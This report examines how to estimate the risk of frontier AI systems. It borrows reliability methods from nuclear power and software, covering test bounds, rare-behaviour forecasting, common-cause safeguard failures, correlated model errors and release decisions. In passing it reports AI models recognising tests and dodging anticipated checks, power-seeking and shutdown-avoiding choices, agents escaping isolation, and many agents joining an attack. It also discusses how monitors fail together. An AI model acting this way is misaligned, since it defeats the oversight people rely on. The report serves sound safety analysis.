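The probability that the failure rate is below 1% also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests, so a 95% confidence bound of 1% does not by itself make that probability 95%. With a uniform prior, 300 runs without a failure do give a probability of about 95%. But this prior puts most of its weight on very high failure rates, which a few successful runs can rule out. An assessor who suspected a rate just above 1% should be much less confident after the same tests that the rate is below 1%.

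Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from research on software reliability, requires only one limited claim from the assessor, such as "I am 70% confident that the failure rate is no more than 0.1%", rather than a whole prior. Analysts then consider every prior that fits the claim and use the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the assessor wants to know how confident to be, after the tests, that the failure rate is no more than 1%. In the worst case, the 70% belongs to a rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 30% to a rate just above 1%, where failures are hardest to detect. The chance of 300 runs without a failure is about 74% at the lower rate and 4.9% at the higher one. The new confidence is

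(0.7 × 0.74) / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.049) = 0.97

The table shows how the result depends on the strength of the original claim:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is no more than 0.1% | Confidence after 300 failure-free runs that it is no more than 1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 97% |
| 30% | 87% |
| 5% | 44% |

With a weak prior, the tests help but do not settle the question. More runs can make up for this, and after 1,000 runs without a failure, even the assessor who started out 5% confident would be more than 99% confident. But if the original claim were only that the rate is no more than 1%, testing would add nothing in the worst case. The prior might put 70% on a rate of exactly 1% and 30% on a rate barely above it, and no realistic number of runs could distinguish the two.

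The method prevents an assessor from adding unsupported optimism through the shape of a prior. But the assessor still has to justify the initial claim, and for frontier AI that justification would have to come from the same uncertain evidence as any other prior. The worst case also covers only the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate in the tests, so the result can still be far too optimistic if real use differs from the tests.

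### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Testers can learn more from each run if they measure how close the AI system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on another, so they measured the probability that each request would produce a specified harmful behaviour, even when that probability was tiny.

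They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of success, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third when the number of requests rises tenfold. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests will have about a 0.2% chance of success, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fitted a line for this kind of trend to the ten highest probabilities in each small sample and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

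The main misuse test used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast a model's behavior on 10,000 to 90,000 requests. It forecast the highest probability that any single request would elicit such information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, which is a clear improvement because underestimates are the more dangerous error.

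Some of the forecasts were still badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but small probabilities matter when people use a system often enough. If each of 100,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

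For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but they covered answers to multiple-choice questions, and the model might act differently when given a real task.

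This method, like OpenAI's 2026 forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 would break its policies, covers only known kinds of behaviour. Jones and colleagues had to specify the harmful behaviour before they could measure its probability. Their method can make P_K more accurate by improving the estimate for a pathway that analysts have already listed, even if no test has ever triggered it. It gives no estimate for behaviours that nobody thought to measure, which belong to P_U.

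### When real use differs from the tests

All these calculations except the two-team estimate assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large samples from the same source, and acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways after release. For example, even millions of successful ordinary conversations would have provided almost no evidence about how OpenAI's agents would behave in July's tests.

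Developers can partly correct for this by testing unusual situations more often than they occur and then weighting the results. But they can do so only for situations they have thought of, so a list of test conditions can be incomplete in the same way as a list of hazards.

Tests also provide less evidence about real use if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose it recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in them. Of 300 runs without a failure, only about 30 show how it would behave in real use, so the bound is again about 9.5% instead of 1%. If it recognised every test, the runs would provide no evidence about real use. This is a practical concern because outside testers found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes appeared to take steps to avoid checks it anticipated. The developer usually doesn't know what share of tests a model recognises, so it can't correct the bound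 with any confidence.

People who misuse AI systems also choose their requests deliberately. If one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly or share it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that somebody finds such a request, not the chance that a random request works.

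Software testers face the same problem with attackers who look for security flaws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the Good–Turing estimate only to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no more efficient a search tool. An AI developer may have more computing power than most attackers but usually has only weeks to test a model before release, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

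Searches can also improve as they go. Many fuzzing tools save inputs that reach new code and build on them, so the chance of finding a particular error rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it. A tester with a full record of the search can apply such a correction, but an AI developer has no record of how quickly future attackers will learn.

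## What if safeguards or components fail together?

A risk model can list every pathway and safeguard and still underestimate the total risk because of how it combines them. Suppose an attacker has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts. In the worst case, all three always fail on the same attempts, so they fail together 10% of the time and the second and third add no protection.

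When several components or safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A flood can stop every pump in a basement, and a badly trained maintenance crew can misadjust every valve. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that such failures can defeat the purpose of spare components. They trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

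### The beta-factor model

The simplest correction divides each safeguard's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) comes from a shared cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each of three safeguards fails with probability p, then

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p and β both at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.0007, or about 1.1%. That is about 11 times the figure for independent failures, even though 90% of each safeguard's failures are independent.

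This could easily change the decision in the invented example. Suppose the analysts calculated their 0.2% pathway by assuming two serious attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of getting past three such safeguards. If β is 10%, the pathway's probability is about 2.1% a year, the total rises from 1% to 2.9%, and the system no longer passes. It passes only if β is about 5% or less. The decision could change even if the analysts' list of pathways and their failure rate for each safeguard were correct.

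According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide for users of reliability software, the beta-factor model assumes that every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs. It therefore cannot represent a cause that disables only two of three safeguards. The alpha-factor model, which US nuclear analysts often use, can represent such a cause because it sorts failure events by how many components failed. If 1,000 events in a group of three pumps included 970 single failures, 20 double failures and 10 triple failures, the alpha factors would be 97%, 2% and 1%.

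*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers estimate these factors from a database of failures at US nuclear plants. When motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1.1% of events involve two pumps. Each of those events counts as a failure for both pumps, so shared causes account for about 2% of each pump's failures. Even a β of 2% would triple the result for the three safeguards, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

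The pump estimate required decades of records, and it varies with the cause. The two-pump share is about 3.5% for failures caused by the environment and 1.5% for those caused by design. Dividing the data by cause leaves fewer events for each estimate. The database recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but 13 in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become harder as the events become rarer.

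These estimates can also be too high. Ma and colleagues report a concern that figures based on pumps in one reactor unit overstate how often pumps in two different units fail together. The NRC warns that modelling uncertainties can exaggerate the potential for common-cause failure.

AI developers do not appear to have a comparable database. To build one, they would have to record every attempt that got past at least one safeguard, and whether the others stopped it. Until they do, any β for AI safeguards is a judgement. A figure taken from pumps would have little basis, because AI safeguards can fail together for reasons that do not apply to pumps, such as shared training data.

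### Other ways to represent dependence

A Bayesian network can represent the shared cause itself. Suppose 10% of attempts involve a situation unlike anything in the safeguards' training data. In those situations each safeguard fails 55% of the time, and otherwise it fails 5% of the time, so its overall failure rate is still 10%. The probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 1.7%

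Nothing disables all three safeguards at once in this example. They fail together because the same attempts are hard for all of them.

To use the network, analysts need to know how often the hard situation arises and how each safeguard performs in it. The amount of data they need grows quickly as they add conditions. A safeguard that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs 8 failure probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues add that standard Bayesian networks cannot contain feedback loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

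A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen form of dependence, without specifying what causes that dependence. The normal copula, for instance, gives each safeguard an imaginary score from a bell curve on every attempt and counts the lowest 10% of scores as failures. If the correlation between each pair of scores is 0.5, all three safeguards fail together about 1.6% of the time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends copulas for cases such as correlated failures across several AI agents, but warns that the right one can be hard to choose.

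Data on pairs of safeguards cannot settle that choice. Suppose all three safeguards fail together in 1% of attempts, exactly one fails in 27% (9% for each), and none fails in the other 72%. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time, and each pair fails together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. An assessor who tested the safeguards two at a time would find no sign of dependence and, by multiplying the three failure rates, would estimate that all three fail together in 0.1% of attempts, a tenth of the actual rate.

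Analysts who don't know how the safeguards' failures are related can still calculate bounds on the probability that all three fail together. That probability cannot exceed the failure probability of the most reliable safeguard, which is 10% here. It could be as low as zero, because each safeguard might catch what the others miss.

| Method | Probability that all three fail | What analysts need besides each safeguard's failure rate |
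|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.1% | Evidence that the failures are unrelated |
| Beta-factor, with β at 10% | 1.1% | The share of failures that come from a shared cause |
| Normal copula, with correlations of 0.5 | 1.6% | A correlation for each pair, and a reason to choose this copula |
| Bayesian network, with the hard situation above | 1.7% | How often the situation arises, and the failure rates with and without it |
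| Worst-case bound | up to 10% | Nothing |

The worst-case bound is often too high to be a useful estimate, but it is a good check on a developer's claims about how much redundancy reduces risk. Adding a fourth safeguard that fails 10% of the time does not lower the bound, but replacing one of the three with a safeguard that fails 1% of the time lowers it to 1%. Testing safeguards together can also lower the bound. If two of them fail together in at most 2% of attempts, all three cannot fail together more often than that. Like the other methods, the bound is reliable only if the individual failure rates are accurate.

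### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes. Engineers already knew that redundant hardware could fail together. An aircraft had crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

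Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program that decided from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They told the students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, not to discuss the work with one another. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran every program on one million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

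The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. Based on the published failure counts, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. The gap is far larger for three or more programs, which would be expected to fail together on less than one test but did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

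Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is not true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero. The shared faults involved students from both universities, so a common teacher or classroom does not explain them.

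Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's programs were small, that the programmers were students who worked without a disciplined process, and that 200 tests were too few. In their own study, they had removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting the programs, and had found only one pair of identical faults among them.

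Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Passing the 200 tests was only an entry requirement, and the students had also tested their own programs. The students' programs failed less often than the programs in the critics' studies that reported failure rates. The critics had also counted identical faults, but independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs. Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Similarly, safeguards with different weaknesses can all fail in the same difficult situation.

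The reply is convincing on the main point, partly because others confirmed the result. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that their failures were not independent. According to that group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the benefit of redundancy depends on how far design faults cause independent failures. The objection that the programs were small is harder to dismiss, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

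Redundancy still helped in the experiment. According to figures in the reply, a single program failed on average in 0.07% of tests, while a majority vote among three failed in about 0.004%, a reduction by a factor of about 17. By a calculation from the same failure counts, voting among programs that failed independently would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 600. An analyst who multiplied the probabilities would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

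Testing can reveal dependence only if joint failures are common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. US aviation rules, for example, in effect allow critical aircraft systems no more than one failure in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

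### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to write extra versions of a program, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with N-version programming again. AI developers also use models to check other models. A filter on users' requests, a monitor that reads an agent's actions and an automated reviewer may all use the same base model, or different models trained on much the same data. If so, they may miss an attack for the same reason.

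*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often many pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A developer who buys safeguards from two suppliers therefore can't assume that the safeguards have different weaknesses.

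The same research found that more accurate models tend to be more correlated. This could offset part of the benefit of better safeguards, or even outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three safeguards improves from a 10% failure rate to 5%, while β rises from 10% to 30%. The probability that all three fail would rise from 1.1% to 1.5%.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

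Instead of taking a majority vote, a safeguard could let any one of the 15 models block a request. Only the 1.6% of cases that all of them got wrong would then get through, although the system would probably block many harmless requests too. That 1.6% is still far more than we would expect if the models' errors were independent. In that case, even if the 14 models other than the best had each been wrong half the time, all 15 would be wrong together on fewer than one question in 100,000. Some of the 1.6% may be questions with a faulty answer key, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

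Other results are weaker. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude shared tended to be confident. But one of the main comparisons had only 12 shared errors, and the result was not statistically significant. This result is a reason to be careful about treating agreement between two companies' models as confirmation, but it does not show how strongly their errors are linked.

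None of these percentages can serve as β. The 87% describes which wrong answers models choose, but joint failure depends on how often both safeguards miss the same attack, whatever the reason. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. Both get 10 of the same questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer on 8 of those. They agree on 80% of the questions they both get wrong, but both are wrong on only 10% of all the questions.

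*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that avoids part of this problem. It is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. In the example above, at least one model is wrong on 30 questions, so the result is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The method also compares each pair's agreement with how often other models agree on the same question, because one tempting wrong answer can make any two models look alike.

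All of this research used questions with known answers. A developer could learn more about its own system by running the same set of attacks against each safeguard separately and counting how many get past all of them. The set would have to include attacks designed to defeat several safeguards at once, because a real attacker would look for those.

### Many copies, and agents that communicate

Copies of one model are the clearest case of a shared cause. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, 8% because of what the model learned and 2% because of chance variation between runs. If a developer ran ten copies and acted when any of them raised an alarm, it might catch nearly all of the 2%, but it would still miss the 8% however many copies it added.

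The same reasoning applies to the agents a monitor is watching. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way around some restriction. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the probability that hundreds succeed is practically zero. If they are identical copies, and 0.1% is the chance that the model can get around the restriction at all, the probability that any succeeds falls to 0.1%, but if one does, all 1,000 do.

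If the agents' chances are independent but the first to succeed can tell the others how, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and the rest may soon follow. A model that treats agents as separate would estimate the chance of a first escape correctly, but would assign almost no probability to an event like the one at Hugging Face, where about 700 agents joined the attack. Analysts who include communication have to estimate both how likely the first success is and how many agents it would reach.

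### What does it cost to model dependence?

Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified. They point out that an AI system's capabilities tend to rise together, so a system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

If safeguards or components tend to fail together, treating their failures as independent makes the estimate too low for any attack that needs all of them to fail. Suppose an attack has three steps, and analysts think the AI system is equally likely to be weak or strong at this kind of work. A weak system succeeds at each step 10% of the time and a strong one 50% of the time. The average for each step is 30%, and multiplying the three averages gives a 2.7% chance that the whole attack succeeds. But a strong system is strong at all three steps, and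 a weak one is weak at all three, so the correct probability is the average of 12.5% (strong) and 0.1% (weak), or 6.3%.

The conditional step probabilities in SaferAI's cyber models partly account for joint failures. An attacker who has completed the early steps is probably using a strong system, so experts should raise their probabilities for the later steps. If Yudkowsky is right about the multiple-stage fallacy, many experts won't raise them enough.

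Estimating every dependence separately would take a lot of work. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Ten parameters also form 120 groups of three, and as in the example with three safeguards, pairs alone do not determine how often three things fail together. Jackson and colleagues note that modelling these dependences may add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling the dependences at all. They see this as a strong practical argument for keeping risk models small.

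A simpler option is to link each parameter to one shared factor, such as the AI system's general ability. Ten parameters then need ten links instead of 45 correlations. This accounts for the most obvious reason the parameters would vary together, but it misses links between particular pairs, such as two safeguards that use the same list of banned topics.

Analysts can also check whether dependence matters before they try to measure it, by calculating the total once assuming independence and once using the worst-case bound. If both results are on the same side of the threshold, and the only doubt is where the true dependence lies between those two extremes, the decision does not depend on the missing data. In the invented example, the results are about 1% and 20%, so the developer would have to find out how often its safeguards fail together.

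Correcting for dependence can also lower the risk estimate, for example when separate pathways tend to occur together. If a developer designs each safeguard to catch what the others miss, the safeguards can fail together less often than independent ones would. Few developers could show this from data today, but the possibility is a good reason to choose a new safeguard that differs from the existing ones, even if it is slightly less accurate alone.

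### When no component fails

Analysts can put some dependencies directly into the model without using a β. Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems with digital control systems at nuclear plants. Redundant copies of the same software may fail together, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense. A single controller may also disable several pieces of equipment that rely on it, and analysts should represent this second problem explicitly in the model's logic. Likewise, if three AI safeguards all send their text to one classification service, that service belongs in the fault tree as a single component whose failure disables all three.

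Components can also cause harm through their interactions, even when each one works as its designers intended. Suppose a company allows one AI agent to read confidential files and write summaries for colleagues, and allows another to publish material from a shared folder to the company's website. If the first agent saves a summary in that folder and the second publishes it, the company has leaked confidential information even though neither agent malfunctioned or broke a rule.

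None of the formulas for dependence can account for this pathway. They start with the probability that each component fails, which here could be zero. If it is, the beta-factor model, a copula, and even the worst-case bound all give zero. A Bayesian network can represent the leak, but only after somebody has thought of it and added it to the diagram. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who co-ran the software experiment, for the point that safety is a property of a whole system and cannot be established by assessing its components separately.

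Raising β to allow for unknown interactions would therefore treat part of P_U as an error in P_K. The allowance would also shrink whenever the individual safeguards improved, even if the interaction remained just as likely. Analysts have to find such pathways by examining how the components affect one another, as STPA does, and then give each one its own branch and probability.

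## How should decisions allow for what an estimate omits?

A developer has to decide whether to deploy its system while some pathways are still missing from the risk model. The developer may have no good estimate of the unmodelled risk, but it can calculate how large that risk would have to be to change the decision.

### The break-even test

In the invented example, the modelled risk is about 1% a year and the limit is 2%. Setting the total risk equal to the limit and solving for the unmodelled risk gives the break-even point:

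P_U = (0.02 − 0.00997) / (1 − 0.00997) = 0.0101

The system passes if the omitted pathways carry a risk below about 1.0% a year, and fails if they carry more. The developer therefore doesn't need an exact figure for P_U, only a convincing reason to believe that it is below 1.0%. The room for omissions shrinks as the modelled risk approaches the limit:

| Modelled risk per year | Break-even unmodelled risk | Share of the total risk the model must capture |
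|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 95% |

The developer would struggle to defend a figure below 1.0%. Applying NASA's margin ratios for a new technology built in a hurry would give a missing risk of 2% or more. Testing could not justify a lower figure either, because if people use the system a million times a year, ruling out an annual risk of 1% would take about 300 million representative uses without a catastrophe. An expert might suggest 0.3%, but people who judge incomplete lists tend to underestimate the missing part.

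Critics of the system would find it just as hard to prove that P_U is above 1.0%, so the result depends on who has to prove their claim. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the burden on the company seeking approval. Under its *RG 1.174*, a guide for reactor operators who want to change their plants, the operator has to justify the methods and data behind its risk assessment. The same rule seems right for AI, since the developer knows its system best and gains from deploying it.

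The developer may already know of some pathways it left out, and these use up part of the 1.0%. Drouin and colleagues describe how a nuclear operator can bound a known omission by assuming the worst credible likelihood and consequences and showing that it would still barely matter. Suppose the developer left out attacks on water systems, but can show that there would be at most two serious attempts a year, each with at most a 0.2% chance of causing the catastrophe. The pathway then adds at most 0.4% a year, which leaves about 0.6% for everything else.

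An outcome counts as "credible" only if relevant experts could believe it and it has a sound technical basis. This rule excludes wild speculation, but it could also exclude an event unlike anything the experts have seen.

### What can a lower bound justify?

A lower bound on the risk is reason enough to reject a system if it exceeds the limit, unless the analysts have overestimated the modelled pathways, but it cannot show that the system is safe even if it falls below the limit.

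A lower bound can also help a developer choose between safeguards, provided that they would affect the omitted pathways about equally. Otherwise the ranking can mislead. For example, a filter that eliminates the 0.5% pathway and a network restriction that halves the risk from every pathway would each cut the modelled risk to about 0.5%. But the restriction would also halve the risk from the omitted pathway, bringing the true total down to about 1.25%, compared with about 2% for the filter.

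Pessimistic assumptions can distort a ranking too. *PRA and Risk‐Informed Decision Making at the NRC* (Siu, 2020) discusses "game over" modelling, in which analysts assume that a serious failure leads straight to disaster. For example, nuclear analysts have often assumed that a reactor's core will be damaged if the reactor loses all electrical power and nobody restores the supply. One study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania estimated that damage would begin after an hour if nobody intervened. At Fukushima, it began in three reactors after 19, 52 and 89 hours.

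Siu, a senior adviser at the NRC giving his personal views, considers this a useful simplification when only the total matters. But the simplification can make a scenario look more important than it is, so operators spend too much of their training on it. It can also lead planners to ignore actions that would help. It isn't always conservative, because real operators may lose time on a plan that cannot work.

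SaferAI's cyber models similarly assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. A better safeguard would not change such a model's risk estimate, so a developer could not use the model to decide whether the safeguard was worth buying.

### How nuclear regulators decide with an incomplete model

The NRC judges a proposed change to a reactor by five principles, only one of which compares a calculated risk with a limit. The change should comply with existing regulations unless the operator is asking for an exemption, preserve defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster), keep sufficient safety margins, and add at most a small amount of risk. The operator should also monitor the effects of the change. Because the other four principles also apply, a low risk estimate cannot make up for a missing layer of protection.

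The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators drop many measures that go beyond adequate protection of the public. Instead, it wants reactors to run with a "prudent margin" above that minimum, because of uncertainty and because new safety issues keep emerging even though the industry is mature. Both reasons apply even more strongly to frontier AI, which is much newer.

NRC staff adjust their scrutiny to the gap between the calculated risk and the limit. Drouin and colleagues divide applications into four bands:

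| Calculated risk | How NRC staff respond |
|---|---|
| About a tenth of the limit or less | They generally don't audit the risk model |
| Within a factor of ten, but not near the limit | They look harder at what peer reviewers found, but an audit is unlikely |
| Slightly above or below the limit | They expect extra precautions and will probably audit the model |
| Well above the limit | They typically reject the change unless it lowers the plant's overall risk |

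The invented system, at half its limit, would probably fall in the second band. Copying a rule like this for AI without the checks around it would be risky, because a developer could get the lightest scrutiny by leaving out the most pathways. NRC staff guard against this by checking whether the model covers enough for the decision, and they can reject an application that leaves something out without good reason. Reviewers of AI systems have no agreed standard of coverage, so they should examine what a model covers no matter how low its risk estimate is.

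Siu illustrates the five principles with the Greek myth of Daedalus, who made wings from feathers, wax and thread. The wings were subject to no regulations and had no defence in depth. Their safety margins were unknown and depended heavily on Daedalus's skill. He had thought of some dangers, such as flying too high or too low, but not all of them. He could have monitored the flight, but that is little help once the wings have broken.

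### Which protections still work when a hazard is missing?

Drouin and colleagues rely on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring to deal with unknown hazards. How much each helps depends on the hazard.

| Protection | When it helps against a hazard the model missed | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of defence | A later layer works whatever started the accident | The hazard disables several layers at once |
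| Margin in the design | The hazard puts a familiar kind of strain on the system | The hazard causes harm in a different way |
| Monitoring | The hazard gives early signs, and somebody is measuring them | The first sign is the catastrophe |
| A precaution against one scenario | The hazard happens to resemble that scenario | The hazard develops differently |

A flood at France's Le Blayais nuclear plant in December 1999 shows how one hazard can weaken several layers of protection. Storm waves swept over and around the dike, and water burst through an internal fire door into important areas. According to Siu, two of the plant's reactors lost outside power. Other affected equipment included emergency cooling pumps at two reactors, and people could not reach the site. Counting outside power, the emergency pumps and off-site help as three separate protections would have overestimated the plant's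 defences.

Siu adds that before Fukushima, analysts sometimes dismissed external hazards such as floods, even though these hazards often proved important when a study included them. The flood at Le Blayais was a warning 11 years before the tsunami. Monitoring reduces risk only if someone applies a warning from one plant to the others.

Precautions against a particular scenario are the most fragile. A nuclear plant with a faulty fire barrier may post a fire watch, which means assigning people to look for signs of fire. Drouin and colleagues point out that a fire watch helps with slow-growing fires but is useless against a high-energy electrical fault. Similarly, staff hired by an AI company to review suspicious conversations may catch a plot that develops over weeks but not an agent that finishes an attack in minutes.

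Even broad protections can depend on the risk model if a company uses the model to show that they are sufficient. The NRC encourages operators to use risk analysis in showing that they have enough defence in depth and margin, which is sensible for checking known accidents. But suppose an AI developer claims that three safeguards are enough because its model rarely shows all three failing together. If the model omits an attack that gets past all of them, the developer's claim about defence in depth will be wrong, and so will its risk estimate.

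A reviewer can avoid this by assuming that something has already gone wrong, without asking how. For example, the reviewer might suppose that an AI agent has reached the open internet by some unspecified route, then check what would stop it from doing damage, how soon anyone would notice, and who could shut it down. The answers don't depend on anyone having listed the route.

### The margin in the EU Code

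The European Union's Code of Practice applies a safety margin to AI. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign must allow a margin when they judge whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and may go ahead only if all these risks are acceptable.

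The margin has to allow for three kinds of problem. The source of the risk may change, for instance if a model becomes more capable after its assessment. The assessment may be weak if testers failed to draw out everything the model can do or if similar assessments have been inaccurate. Safeguards may also fail, or somebody may get around them. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size.

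Suppose the developer in the invented example raises its estimate by 20% for later improvements in the AI model, by 50% for weak testing and by 30% for failing safeguards. The adjusted risk is 1% × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 2.3%, so the system fails. But all three factors scale up the risk from pathways already in the risk model. A missing pathway would count as a weakness of the assessment, so the developer should arguably make a separate allowance for it.

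The Code mainly expects companies to define levels of risk by what a model can do, so most will not be working with a probability. A margin then means acting before the model reaches the next level. Suppose a developer decides that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a cyberattack test. If better prompting might add 10 percentage points and improvements after the test another 8, the developer should add those safeguards when the model scores 42%. This margin protects against underestimating the model's skill, but does much less against a model that uses its existing skill in a way nobody expected, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

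### Safeguards that don't depend on the pathway

Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking of protective measures from other safety-critical industries. Designers should first make the product itself less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions last. Devices can fail and people can ignore instructions, but a danger that designers have removed is likely to stay removed.

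For AI, the closest equivalent to safe design may be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. A model that lacks the knowledge to make pathogens more infectious can't help anyone do it, whether the request comes from a terrorist, a careless student or another AI agent. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that developers can build models that robustly lack knowledge of complex areas such as science and engineering. Simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language, seem harder to remove. Filtering is also expensive and prone to error, partly because internet text is in so many languages, and it can make the training data worse.

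Restricting an AI system's access to company networks, bank accounts or laboratory equipment, for example, can work in the same way. In the invented example, a restriction that cut the risk from every pathway by a quarter would lower the true total from about 2.5% to 1.9%, and the system would pass. The developer could not demonstrate this, because it doesn't know about the 1.5% pathway.

Developers should test even a broad safeguard by trying to get past it, and should not rely on it alone. Cutting agents off from the internet should protect against almost any attack on outsiders, but in July OpenAI's isolation failed because agents could reach shared internal services.

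### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from an unknown pathway by releasing its model to a few people first. The EU Code gives the example of starting with vetted users and widening access as monitoring results come in. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model, because it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

How much the developer learns depends on how many warning signs a pathway produces. Suppose the omitted 1.5% pathway would produce 1,000 detectable near misses for every catastrophe, or 15 a year at full use, and that near misses and catastrophes both rise in proportion to use. Releasing the system to 1% of users for a month would give only about a 1% chance of seeing a near miss. Releasing it to 10% of users for six months would raise that chance to about 53%, and the chance of a catastrophe from that pathway would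 still be less than 0.1%. A short trial with few users therefore carries little risk but provides little evidence that full release is safe.

The developer also needs to decide in advance what to measure and what result will make it stop. Drouin and colleagues describe a useful procedure from nuclear power. When an operator relaxes the requirements for a piece of equipment, nobody can predict exactly how much less reliable it will become. The operator assumes that failures will rise by some factor, shows that the added risk would still be small, and monitors the equipment to check that the real increase stays below that factor.

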